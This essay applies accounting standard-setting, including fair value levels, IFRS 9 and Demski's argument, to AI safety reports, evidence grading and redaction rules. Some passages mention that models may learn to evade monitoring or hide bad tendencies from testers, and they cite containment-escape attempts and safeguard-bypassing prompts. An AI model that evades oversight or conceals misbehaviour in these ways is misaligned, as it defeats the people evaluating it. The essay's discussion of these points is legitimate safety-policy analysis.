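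The financial crisis soon tested the levels severely. Trading in many mortgage securities almost stopped, and banks complained that fair value forced them to record losses based on other banks' desperate sales. Supporters of fair value replied that its definition already excluded forced sales and that the losses were mostly real. Congress ordered a study, and in December 2008 the SEC advised against suspending fair value. In April 2009, a few weeks after a hostile congressional hearing, FASB issued more guidance on measuring fair value when trading has fallen sharply. It kept the three levels but gave banks more room to use their own models instead of recent prices.

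In this dispute, the framework mostly supplied vocabulary. One side could appeal to relevance and the other to what was then called reliability, but the framework gave no way to weigh the two against each other. Sorting the figures by their inputs made the dispute less urgent, because readers who distrusted models could see how much of a bank's assets depended on them. A bank with $50 billion in level 1 and $1 billion in level 3 deserves different scrutiny from one with the amounts reversed.

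The rule about the lowest significant input would be useful for safety reports. A developer's judgement that a model is safe to release may rest on a test score that outsiders can reproduce, a safeguard failure rate that they can partly check, and a guess about how many criminals will try to misuse the model. If the guess significantly affects the conclusion, the conclusion deserves no more confidence than the guess. Vishwarupe and colleagues' proposal also has three levels, but they depend on who may examine the evidence, and the guess would still be a guess even if the developer published everything behind it.

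### Loan losses before and after the crisis

A bank that makes a thousand loans expects some borrowers to default, though it doesn't know which. Under the IASB's old standard, IAS 39, a bank could record a loss only when it had objective evidence that something had already gone wrong, such as a missed payment. It had to ignore losses from future events, however likely.

The rule was meant to stop banks from building up vague reserves in good years and releasing them in bad ones to make their profits look steady, as they had sometimes done. Its defenders could appeal to verifiability, because objective evidence gave auditors something to check, and to neutrality, because it left managers less room for bias. Critics appealed to relevance and faithful representation. A bank charges risky borrowers extra interest to cover expected defaults, but under the rule it recorded the extra interest as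 profit from the first year and the defaults only when they arrived, so its early profits were too high.

The crisis made the critics' case much stronger, because banks recorded many losses long after investors had begun to expect them. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20 countries called on accounting boards to make banks consider a broader range of credit information. The IASB's first proposal, later that year, would have spread the losses expected at the start of each loan over its life by deducting them gradually from interest. The IASB thought this best reflected the economics of lending, but banks said it would be extremely difficult to operate because they kept interest and credit-risk data in separate systems.

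IFRS 9, which the IASB completed in July 2014, is a compromise. Under this standard, a bank that makes a loan records the losses it expects from defaults in the next 12 months. If the risk of default later increases significantly, it records the losses it expects over the loan's whole life. Under the model FASB chose in 2016, banks record expected losses over the loan's whole life from the start.

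Suppose a bank makes 1,000 five-year loans of $1,000 each. It expects ten borrowers to default each year and to repay nothing. Soon afterwards, economists forecast a severe recession, and the bank raises its estimate to 120 defaults in total, although no borrower has yet missed a payment. Leaving out discounting, and assuming that the forecast counts as a significant increase in risk for all the loans, the bank records these total losses:

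| | When it makes the loans | After the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| IAS 39 | $0 | $0 |
| IFRS 9 | $10,000 | $120,000 |
| FASB's 2016 model | $50,000 | $120,000 |

The IAS 39 figure is easy to verify but leaves out the coming losses. The IFRS 9 figure jumps twelvefold when expected defaults rise only from 50 to 120, because the bank also moves from a 12-month to a lifetime estimate. FASB's model avoids that jump, but it records a $50,000 loss on the day the bank makes the loans, even if the interest rate fully compensates for the expected defaults. The IASB objected to a lifetime model mainly for this reason. It defended its own 12-month period as a practical approximation that was cheaper to apply than its first proposal, so the cost constraint strongly influenced the result.

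The first serious downturn under the new models came in 2020. As the pandemic spread, the IASB told companies not to apply IFRS 9 mechanically, and Congress let American banks postpone FASB's model, which the largest banks had just begun to use. The IASB finished a review of the IFRS 9 rules in 2024 and concluded that they were broadly working as intended.

The framework did not decide this dispute either. The crisis and the G20 created the pressure for change, and the two boards then adopted different models even though they had written the chapter on qualitative characteristics together. The chapter did narrow the argument. After 2010 verifiability was only an enhancing characteristic, so a board could no longer reject expected losses merely because nobody could check them in advance. But the chapter contains no answer to whether a loss on the first day misrepresents a fairly priced loan,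 so the boards still had to decide that themselves.

A safety report that covered only confirmed incidents would have the same fault as IAS 39, since it would show no risk until someone had suffered harm. The fault is harder for developers to correct than for banks. A bank can compare its estimates with decades of defaults, and within a few years it will learn whether 120 borrowers failed to pay. A developer estimating the chance of a rare disaster has no such record, and even after ten years without a disaster, it would know little about whether its estimate was right.

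## Objections to conceptual frameworks and the evidence on whether they work

The disputes over oil reserves, market values and bad loans ended without the framework deciding them, and some critics think this was to be expected. One objection is that no list of qualities could identify the way of reporting that is best for everyone. Critics also object that the qualities are too vague to constrain a board, and that boards mainly use them to justify what they already want to do.

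### Demski's impossibility argument

Demski (1973), in *The General Impossibility of Normative Accounting Standards*, criticised theories that choose between accounting methods by standards such as relevance, objectivity and verifiability. FASB published its own list seven years later, but the argument applies to that list too. It uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, and goes roughly as follows:

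1. Information is valuable to people only if it improves their decisions.
2. A reporting system sorts the possible situations into groups and tells readers which group the real one belongs to. One system is at least as fine as another if it makes every distinction that the other makes.
3. A system is certain to be at least as good as another for every user, whatever their decisions and beliefs, only if it is at least as fine.
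4. In many choices between accounting methods, neither system is at least as fine as the other.
5. The better system then depends on the user, so no standard that ignores users' preferences and beliefs can always identify it.

The value of a reporting system to one user, before counting its cost, is:

*V* = Σ *P*(*m*) × max E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *m*]

Here *P*(*m*) is the chance that the user receives message *m*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the payoff from action *a* in situation *s*. After each message, the user takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

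Suppose a company is equally likely to be growing, stagnant or failing. Report A reveals only whether it is growing, and report B reveals only whether it is failing. An investor who buys shares gains $12 if the company is growing and loses $6 otherwise. A lender who renews a loan loses $12 if the company is failing and gains $6 otherwise. Either can decline and get nothing. Their expected gains are:

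| | Report A: growing or not | Report B: failing or not | Report C: all three situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | $4 | $2 | $4 |
| Lender | $2 | $4 | $4 |

With report A, the investor buys only if the company is growing, which is worth 12/3 = $4. With report B, the investor buys unless the company is failing, which is worth (12 − 6)/3 = $2. For the lender, report B is worth more than report A. The two reports could be equally accurate, verifiable, prompt and clear, so those qualities would not help a board choose between them. Naming the primary users would not help either, since FASB's primary users include both investors and lenders.

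Report C is finer than the other two and at least as good for both users. But it raises their combined gain by only $2, from $6 to $8, so it is not worth producing if it costs $3 more than the others.

Different beliefs can also reverse the ranking. Suppose two analysts each win $10 for correctly guessing the company's situation, and both put the chance of stagnation at 50 per cent. The first puts growth at 30 per cent and failure at 20 per cent, so expects to win $8 with report A and $7 with report B. The second puts growth at 20 per cent and failure at 30 per cent, so expects to win $7 with report A and $8 with report B.

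Even a single shareholder may need different reports for different purposes. *An Economics Perspective on Financial Reporting Objectives* argues that the boards were wrong to treat stewardship as part of investment decisions, because the two uses require information with different properties. Christensen (2010), in *Conceptual frameworks of accounting from an information perspective*, also concludes that the usual list of characteristics does not adequately aggregate what users want to know.

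### Replies to Demski

R. J. Chambers, an Australian accounting theorist, replied that if the proof were right, universities should stop teaching accounting. He thought accountants would eventually agree, as chemists had agreed about combustion after a long period of confusion. Demski answered that Chambers was assuming an ideal form of accounting and ranking the alternatives by how close they come to it, whereas his own analysis started from people's preferences, beliefs and opportunities. Demski's argument is stronger, because the chemists disagreed about a fact, while the investor and the lender in the example agree on all the facts and still want different reports.

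In 1977, Barry Cushing looked for a standard that a board could meet. He called an accounting principle optimal if it gave every user an expected payoff at least as high as any alternative, with the rules in all other areas held constant. By that definition, reports A and B are not optimal, but report C is if users don't have to pay for it. Bejan questioned whether Cushing could judge a change in accounting rules by its effect on users alone. A new rule can also change how companies behave. The small oil producers, for example, claimed that successful efforts accounting would discourage exploration.

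Setting accounting rules one at a time, while holding the others constant, also causes problems. Bromwich found that this approach gives the best result, even for one person, only under fairly restrictive conditions. He suggested that boards consider closely connected standards together. For example, a bank owns a bond worth $100 and owes a matching debt of $100, and a rise in interest rates cuts the value of each to $90. If a new rule requires the bond to be reported at market value but an older rule keeps the debt at $100, the bank reports a $10 loss although it is no worse off.

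Some later work avoids Demski's result by limiting the situations it considers. *Is Accounting an Information Science?* (2017) finds that accounting can rank information systems consistently under three restrictions on the environment. *On the Possibility of Socially-Accepted Accounting Standards* (Magee, Bertomeu and Schneider, 2016) treats the choice of a standard as a vote among people who know what their own assets are worth. If any standard is allowed, none can win the required majority against every rival, whatever the size of that majority. The result changes if standards must sort news in order, so that none can group the best and worst news together while separating the middling. Full disclosure is then the only stable choice at some required majority, which is about 63 per cent for many common distributions. However, these voters resemble companies more than readers, and a standard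 they accept may not be the one readers need.

The most convincing reply is that the characteristics can rule out reports that are worse for everyone, which makes a framework useful even if it doesn't identify the best report. Suppose the preparer of report A makes random mistakes and gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. The investor hears "growing" correctly with probability 1/4 and wrongly with probability 1/6, so the expected gain from buying on that message falls from $4 to 12/4 − 6/6 = $2. The lender's expected gain also halves, from $2 to $1. Both want the preparer to stop making mistakes, and a board can require that without knowing anything about their decisions.

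Even if this reply is right, much of Demski's argument still holds, because the hard disputes, such as the one between original cost and fair value, are like the choice between reports A and B. In those disputes, a board has to decide whose needs matter more.

### Whether the characteristics are too vague

The second objection is that qualities don't constrain a board, because people who apply them to the same case don't usually reach similar conclusions. A board member could then describe almost any treatment they favour as relevant and faithful.

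Researchers usually cite *Using the FASB's Qualitative Characteristics in Accounting Policy Choices* (Joyce, Libby and Sunder, 1982) as evidence that even former members of FASB and its predecessor board disagreed when they judged accounting treatments by those characteristics. Inexperience is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since few people could have had more practice at such decisions. However, the predecessor board's members had set standards before FASB published its list in 1980, and that list included "reliability", a word FASB later found that people understood in several ways. FASB has since replaced the word, and people might agree more under the present definitions, but that one change is weak evidence that they would.

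The boards cannot settle such disagreements by measuring the characteristics. Researchers have found many correlations between accounting figures and share prices, and FASB accepts these as considerable evidence that the figures are relevant and faithful. But the studies cannot measure faithfulness separately from relevance. If a bank's share price hardly moves when it announces its expected loan losses, investors may think the losses unimportant or may not believe the estimate. A board would want to drop the disclosure in the first case and improve it in the second.

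FASB's two predecessor texts discussed publishing statistics on how faithful a figure is, and FASB notes that some companies already disclose one, value at risk. Suppose a bank estimates that it will lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. Over 250 days, readers should expect two or three such losses. If there are 12, the estimate was probably too low. Readers can test some repeated estimates against results in this way, but they would learn much less from a single estimate of what a lawsuit will cost. FASB also says the boards have found no way to quantify faithfulness for a financial report.

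Christopher Nobes and Christian Stadler (2015) studied changes in accounting policies by companies using IFRS and found that managers refer to the qualitative characteristics when they explain these changes. This shows that the vocabulary has spread beyond the standard-setting boards, but it is weaker evidence that the characteristics affected the decisions. IAS 8 requires companies to justify voluntary changes in those terms, so a company that changed its policy to raise its profits would have to give the same reason as one that wanted to inform its investors.

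Accounting standards are often loosely connected to the framework. *Gaps in the conceptual framework*, an early version of a paper by Barker and Teixeira, observes that the IASB's framework concentrates on assets and liabilities, while many of its requirements start from the income statement. Those requirements do not follow from the framework and have to be reconciled with it afterwards. Changes to the list of qualities can have little effect even on the rest of the framework. When the IASB restored prudence in 2018, it left the word out of the main text of its chapter on measurement, although measurement involves many of companies' most uncertain judgements. Measurement uncertainty had more influence, since both that chapter and the one on when to record an item include it among the factors the board should consider.

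Better drafting might answer part of this objection. *A framework for financial reporting standards* (2010) argues that a framework should place specific restrictions on which standards are admissible, and offers a model that does so. A board could not then use its framework to defend almost any result. But a specific restriction can be wrong, and a board that discovers this must either change its framework or ignore it.

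Fisher et al. (2006), in *Impact of FASB Qualitative Characteristics on the Promulgation of SFAS*, note that FASB's two predecessors sometimes contradicted their earlier rules and made decisions slowly, and suggest that the lack of a framework may have contributed to their demise. This is some evidence that even vague principles help, but the comparison is poor because FASB also had full-time members, unlike its immediate predecessor, and operated for its first five years without any Concepts Statements.

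### Frameworks as justification

Nicholas Dopuch and Shyam Sunder made the third objection in 1980, in a review of FASB's early work on its framework. A private board needs companies and governments to accept its authority, and it looks more authoritative if its rules appear to follow from neutral principles. But the principles are so broad that both sides in a dispute can appeal to them. In the oil and gas dispute, for instance, supporters of either cost method could cite FASB's definitions in its favor. Dopuch and Sunder therefore thought that the framework would improve FASB's public standing more than its decisions.

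Companies use accounting theories in a similar way. They look for principles that justify supporting or opposing a proposed rule, depending on whether they would gain or lose from it. Regulation can therefore increase the number of theories without bringing anyone closer to agreement.

Later research on the boards supports part of this account. Carsten Erb and Christoph Pelger (2015) studied how FASB and the IASB replaced "reliability". More than 90 per cent of those who responded to the boards objected to the change as first proposed. One IASB member described reliability as "a stumbling block on the road to pushing fair value", which suggests that at least some members changed the principle to get the accounting they preferred. Karthik Ramanna argued in 2022 that playing down reliability, and especially verifiability, would eventually make financial reports worse. *The Social Value of FASB*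 supports his argument by pointing out that managers' pay and promotion give them reasons to overstate performance.

Pelger found something similar in 2016 about stewardship. The boards' 2008 draft referred to investors' "decisions", but late in the drafting the wording became "resource allocation decisions". Pelger concluded that the change was deliberate and prevented anyone from reading stewardship as a separate purpose of financial reports. In 2018 the IASB said it had never intended the phrase to exclude decisions about managers.

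A member's preference for fair value doesn't make the arguments for it wrong, and defenders of frameworks can reply that a shared vocabulary makes a board's reasons public and open to challenge. The boards received 179 responses to their 2006 discussion paper on the characteristics and 142 to the draft that followed, and they published their reasons for rejecting many of the suggestions. Critics could point to the removal of prudence and stewardship, and the IASB restored both words in 2018. If the IASB wanted its framework only for show, it would have little reason to promise to explain departures from it, although that promise is easy to keep if the framework is vague enough to avoid most conflicts.

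The history only partly supports the reply. Public argument led the IASB to change its text, but eight years after the boards had overridden most of their respondents. It did not persuade FASB to restore either word, and the words the IASB restored had little visible effect on the other chapters of its framework. A shared vocabulary makes it easier to show that a board's reasons are poor, but someone outside the board must have the power to make it respond.

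### How the objections apply to safety reports

Demski's argument is stronger for safety reports because their readers differ more. Investors and lenders both want to know about a company's future, whereas a government may want to know what a model can do without safeguards, and a hospital may want to know what the model refuses to do with safeguards in place. Sunder, in *What Is Better Accounting?*, notes that groups of users may even have "diametrically opposed interests", and safety reports are an extreme case because criminals can read them too.

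The usual argument for a more detailed report is weaker when criminals can read it too. In Demski's setting, extra detail can't hurt a user who gets it free, because the user can ignore it. But suppose a developer names the two stages, out of ten, at which its model helps someone make a weapon. Governments can strengthen their defences at those stages, but criminals also learn where to use the model. The public might be safer with a report that gives only the number of stages, even if the detailed one costs nothing to produce.

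The problem is easier to manage in one respect when few companies report. A board that writes rules for thousands of companies has to consider the cost of every extra disclosure. A handful of large AI developers could afford to write a detailed report for governments and a less detailed one for the public, so a board writing rules for them would less often have to choose a single version.

The charge of vagueness is harder to assess. In accounting, words like "material" have taken some of their meaning from decades of audits and court cases, and safety reports have almost no such history. Testing methods also change so quickly that developers may abandon a test before people agree on what a faithful description of it includes. But specific rules would go out of date even sooner, so a safety board has more reason than an accounting board to rely on general principles. Some safety results are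 easier to check than company accounts, because two teams can test the same model repeatedly and compare their scores, although they cannot check an estimated chance of disaster this way.

The legitimation objection is the most serious one for AI, at least if the planned standards body takes the form described in press reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would create the body that sets their own reporting rules, without government oversight. FASB's members must cut ties with their former employers, and they hear from thousands of companies, investors and auditors with different interests. Three developers might agree on principles that fit the reports they already publish, and few outsiders would have enough access to their models to show what those principles left out.

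Even a self-serving framework would give critics something to quote. For example, if Anthropic had endorsed a definition of neutrality, critics such as the blogger thezvi could ask the company to justify being more cautious about one danger threshold than about another.

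## Where the characteristics conflict in AI safety reports

Even a developer that accepted every definition in accounting's framework would sometimes have to trade some of one characteristic for more of another. FASB's procedure for choosing information is of limited help with these trade-offs. A preparer uses it to find the most relevant information that is available and can be faithfully represented, but FASB notes that its description of the procedure leaves out the effects of the enhancing characteristics and the cost constraint. Four conflicts that arose in safety reports in 2026 each involve an enhancing characteristic or the cost constraint.

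### Publishing on release day or waiting for outside testers

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and published its safety report the same day. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside organisations that tested the model before release. METR (2026) called its evaluation preliminary. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

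METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not try to verify that the model was below any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment, or whether its aims and behaviour are what its developer intends. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

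The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that external testing produced findings consistent with the company's conclusion about AI research. That may well be accurate, but many readers will take it to mean that outsiders checked the threshold, which METR did not set out to do.

Timeliness and verifiability are both enhancing characteristics, which FASB does not rank. A report published on release day and a better-checked one published two months later could be equally relevant and faithful, so FASB's procedure does not determine when to publish. Accountants have a simpler problem because a company cannot postpone the end of its financial year. An AI developer could delay a model's release until the report has been thoroughly checked, and still publish the report on release day.

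One possible rule is to publish on release day with whatever checks are complete. Readers then have the report when they decide whether to use the model, but the outside results may come much later or never. METR warns that, because its capacity is limited, it may not measure a model's time horizon until some time after release, or at all. Haste also causes mistakes. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had given the alignment risk as "low" when the body of the report had "very low". It also admitted that it had described a change to the marking of one benchmark but had run the tests behind its published scores before making that change.

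A second rule would make developers delay each release until outside testers finish. This is the best rule for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, since nobody can recall them. For other models it may be impractical. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 three weeks later, so a testing team that needed six weeks for each release would fall further behind with each one. Waiting would also leave some claims unsettled. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) explained that conventional testing before release cannot show whether models are merely learning to evade monitoring, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges current evaluations cannot identify every failure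 before deployment.

The third possibility is a dated report that marks unverified claims and commits the developer to an update. Listed American companies do something similar. Auditors review their quarterly accounts but normally don't audit them, so the accounts are labelled unaudited, and audited accounts follow at the end of the year. In a safety report, each claim should be labelled separately. A label for Opus 5.5 could have read: "METR tested the model's research ability for ten business days. It did not assess alignment."

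Without the update, the label is only a disclaimer. A board could require the update within 60 days of release and make the developer publish what the testers found and what they could not finish. If the developer missed the date, it would have to withdraw the claim. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a similar rule for audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They note that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its systems. Under their rule, auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer held.

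The main weakness of dated reports is that most people read about a model when it comes out, and few will return for the update. Developers might also treat the 60 days as permission to skip outside testing before release. A board could address both problems fairly well by requiring some outside testing of dangerous capabilities before any release, and full testing before a developer publishes weights. Dated reports would then be for models the developer can still withdraw.

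### Keeping a saturated test or replacing it

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. A developer that replaces a saturated test with a harder one learns more about its new model but loses the comparison with older models. The problem is getting worse, at least for tests of AI research ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

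FASB's procedure favours the harder test, because relevance is a fundamental characteristic and comparability is only an enhancing one. But the procedure is less helpful when readers need the comparison itself. A government planning for next year's models wants to know how fast models are improving, and it cannot learn that from one score on a new test, however relevant the test is to the latest model.

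The loss is smaller than it seems, though, because a saturated test is also bad at comparing new models with each other. In METR's formula for time horizons, if the slope *β* is 1, a model with a horizon of *h* hours has a chance of *h*/(*h* + *t*) of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours. Here are the results for two invented models, one with a horizon of 20 hours and the other with 80:

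| Length of task | 20-hour model | 80-hour model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| 40 hours | 33% | 67% | 33 points |

Chance alone could easily produce a four-point gap on a hundred one-hour tasks. Because the test is saturated, a reader would think the models were about equally good, even though one can handle tasks four times as long.

The old test still provides a link to older models, and developers can preserve it by running both tests for one release. But if the two newest models score 98 and 99 per cent on the old test, readers can learn almost nothing from their results about how old scores translate into new ones. The developer should therefore also run the new test on an older model that had a middling score on the old test.

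Running both can also show how far a trend depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time of time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over a year, that is the difference between a tenfold and a seventeenfold increase. A reader who saw the two figures in separate reports might think progress had accelerated. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. It also thinks the better test was worth a slight change in what it measured. A board could reduce this problem by requiring developers to write down their selection criteria before they see how models perform on the new tasks.

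Changes to danger thresholds also make comparisons unreliable. In its report on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic described a new wording of its threshold for AI research as a clarification. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the new wording raised the threshold, so readers can't infer from Opus 4.8 falling below it whether the model had reached the old one. Anthropic could have judged the model against both wordings, which would have taken much less work than running two sets of tests.

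Developers cannot run a harder test if nobody has made one. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated by the time of its February 2026 Risk Report, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi later complained that these tests were still fully saturated, that Anthropic was "going on vibes" and that he saw no sign of a fix. Even if all 16 employees had agreed, and Anthropic had picked them at random from a large staff, about one in six of their colleagues could still have disagreed.

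In this situation a developer should say plainly that it has no adequate test. It can keep publishing the saturated results to continue the old series, but they are no longer evidence that the model is below a threshold. That conclusion now depends on judgement, which is much harder for outsiders to check.

### Judgements that outsiders cannot check

Two conclusions in the Opus 5.5 report matter to almost every reader. Anthropic states its internal measures do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it can attribute to AI, and it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

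Under FASB's procedure, Anthropic would publish both, because they are highly relevant and the company can faithfully describe them as its own judgements. The procedure does not check for verifiability. When nobody can yet verify a piece of information, FASB asks mainly for the assumptions and methods behind it. FASB does not explain how a report should distinguish such a judgement from a test result that anyone can reproduce.

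An invented example shows why the first conclusion is hard to check. A developer produces 2.6 times as much research as it did a year ago, and its staff has grown by 60 per cent. If research grows in proportion to staff, AI accounts for a factor of 2.6/1.6, or about 1.6. But new staff may add less than existing ones. If research grows only with the square root of staff, the factor for AI is 2.6/1.26, or about 2.1. Whether AI has doubled the pace therefore depends on which assumption is right, and an auditor with full access couldn't confirm that, only the size of the staff and perhaps the amount of research. METR's later estimate for Anthropic, about 1.9 and possibly up to 3, also spans 2.

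Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its rating of misalignment risk on several judgements, mostly worded as likelihoods. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean a 1 per cent chance that such misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" to mean a 75 per cent chance that the mitigations work. The chance that the misalignment exists and the mitigations fail is then 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.25 per cent. Another reader might take the same words to mean 10 and 55 per cent, which gives 0.10 × 0.45, or 4.5 per cent. The second figure is 18 times the first, and both readers could call the risk low.

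A change in the rating can be just as ambiguous. In February, Anthropic rated the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work "very low but not negligible". Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating from very low to low in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 because disclosures of incidents had made it less certain. Someone who saw only the labels could not tell whether the models had become more dangerous or Anthropic had become less sure.

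A strict board could forbid developers to rely on claims that nobody else can examine. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose this rule for conference papers, where authors could mention such claims only as context. The rule would work badly for safety reports, because Anthropic would still have to judge the overall risk before releasing a model, but readers could no longer see or criticise that judgement. Publishing the judgement in the same form as the test results is not much better, because readers may think it has the same support.

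It would be better to grade each claim by its evidence, as accountants grade fair values. The weakest input that significantly affects a claim would determine its grade:

| Grade | Weakest significant input | Example for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | A result that any outsider can reproduce | A score on a public coding benchmark |
| B | A result that an outsider could reproduce with confidential access | About 85 per cent fewer attempts than Opus 5 to get round containment |
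| C | A judgement or assumption that no available test can settle | AI has not doubled the pace of development; misalignment risk is low |

The example for grade B comes from an internal test described by Help Net Security. Anthropic's decision that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, its second biological threshold, would get a C. The company found that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses Anthropic considered disqualifying. Outsiders with access could reproduce the test scores, but deciding which weaknesses disqualify a model takes judgement.

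The grades describe the kind of evidence, so a report should state separately who has checked each claim. Anthropic's August Risk Report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review may catch errors, but it is not an independent check, because Anthropic makes Claude and the assessment is about Claude models.

One objection is that almost every important conclusion would get a C, so readers would soon ignore the grades. A developer could make the grades more useful by showing how far each C-grade conclusion depends on its assumptions, as companies must for some level 3 fair values. In the staffing example, it could state that its conclusion would be reversed if a 60 per cent increase in staff alone would have raised output by less than 30 per cent, since 2.6/1.3 is 2. Critics could then dispute that assumption without seeing the company's records.

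Grades could also encourage developers to rely on weak tests that are easy to reproduce, such as a simple biology quiz, which would earn an A. A board should therefore not set a minimum grade for releasing a model or treat an A as a sign of safety. A low count of misbehaviour can also be reproducible but poor evidence that a model is safe. METR says that if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies than GPT-5.6 Sol, it might become more worried about catastrophic misalignment, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

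### Details that could help an attacker

Some information makes a report more complete but also more dangerous. Accounting's nearest concept is the cost constraint, which requires the benefits of reporting something to justify its costs. Companies do most of the work of collecting, checking and distributing the information, but FASB notes that investors and lenders ultimately bear the cost through lower returns, though they also benefit by making better decisions. When FASB proposes a standard, it asks companies, users, auditors and academics about the likely costs and benefits, sometimes with questionnaires and field tests. Their answers have led it to change proposals to cut costs while keeping most of the benefit.

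This works for ordinary costs because the people who pay are largely the people who benefit. If a new disclosure costs a company $2 million a year and is worth $3 million to its investors, they are better off with it. But suppose a developer publishes a prompt that gets round its safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Publication costs the developer almost nothing, and researchers learn something useful. The people who might die in an attack had no part in writing the report and may never read it, so a survey of developers and readers would leave them out.

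FASB also describes cost as a characteristic of the process used to provide information, not of the information itself. The danger from the prompt comes from the information, so a framework for safety reports needs a separate limit for harm to third parties.

That limit conflicts with completeness, which is part of a fundamental characteristic. FASB's definition eases the conflict somewhat, because a complete description includes what a user needs to understand the item, and users need different things. The public can understand that testers got round a safeguard in 3 of 50 attempts without seeing the prompts. A government preparing defences may need the prompts too. In the Opus 5.5 report, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It can publish that conclusion safely, but someone checking it would need to know what the testers tried and how Anthropic defines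 "critical".

The law in California and the EU's code both let developers remove details from what they publish:

| | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounds for removal** | Protecting trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or complying with the law | Keeping safeguards effective and protecting sensitive commercial information |
| **Explanation to readers** | The nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows | No express requirement in the public summary |
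| **Full text** | The developer keeps the redacted information for five years | The AI Office receives the full report |

California gives readers more explanation than the EU does, but an EU official is more likely to have read the parts missing from the public report. Under SB 53, a developer need not send the state an unredacted copy of the report it publishes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence about risks while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. Verification will be difficult if officials see only the public version.

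Both texts also treat commercial secrets much like dangers to the public, but the two should be handled differently. If a competitor copies a training method, the developer bears the loss, so a board can weigh that loss against the benefit to readers under the ordinary cost constraint. A developer should not be able to cite commercial secrecy to hide evidence that its model is dangerous.

IAS 37, the IASB's accounting standard on provisions, also lets a company withhold information in extremely rare cases where disclosing it would seriously prejudice the company's position in a dispute. For example, the company might withhold how much it expects to pay to settle a lawsuit. It must still describe the general nature of the dispute, disclose that it has withheld information and give the reason. A safety board could adopt the last two duties with little change, though it would have to allow withholding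 in more cases.

The obvious solution is to publish one version of a report and give another to selected readers in confidence, as some developers already do. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic's policy commits it to minimising redactions in its public risk reports and giving external reviewers private versions. Even so, Anthropic redacted important parts of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audited companies give the full report to their boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and release a summary or redacted version to the public.

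Security can become a pretext for removing unfavourable findings. If a full report has 20 findings, six of them unfavourable, a developer might remove five of the six on security grounds, and each removal might be defensible. The unfavourable share would then fall from 30 per cent in the full report to one in 15, or about 7 per cent, in the public version. A reviewer who assessed the redactions one at a time might approve them all without noticing that the public version had become misleading.

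METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on trust. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post because METR had received confidential information. METR understood informally that the teams would check only for secrets, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also defended confidentiality, since developers can share technical details with outsiders more freely if the details stay private. Banning confidential reports would probably reduce what testers learn without giving the public any more information.

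Four rules would make the pretext harder to use:

- The developer labels each redaction as protecting the public or protecting the business.
- It may withhold a method of attack, but not the existence of a failure, how often it happened or what the developer concluded from it.
- An independent reader of the full report compares the two versions and states publicly whether the full one would lead to a materially different view of the risk.
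- That reader can publish disagreements without the developer's approval, leaving out only the dangerous details.

The third rule addresses the example of the 20 findings, because the reader has to judge the public version as a whole. Developers would probably resist the fourth rule most, since they would lose the kind of veto that OpenAI had. Without the fourth rule, though, the developer could block the statement that the third rule requires.

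A confidential version that lists a model's unfixed weaknesses is valuable to criminals, and each additional reader might leak it. A regulator could read the most dangerous pages on the developer's premises and keep no copy. The developer should also set a date to review each security redaction, and publish the redacted details once it has fixed the flaw and they no longer help anyone attack its models or other companies'.

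## What a foundational document for AI safety reports would state

Rules about redactions and evidence grades would be easier to apply consistently if they came from one document stating what safety reports are for. Nobody appears to have written such a document, but California's SB 53, the EU's code and two voluntary texts contain some of what it would need.

### What existing texts say about quality

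One of the voluntary texts is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. The OECD runs the framework, in which organisations answer structured questions about the 11 actions in the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). The first round produced 25 reports, and OECD (2026) announced a second version of the framework in May.

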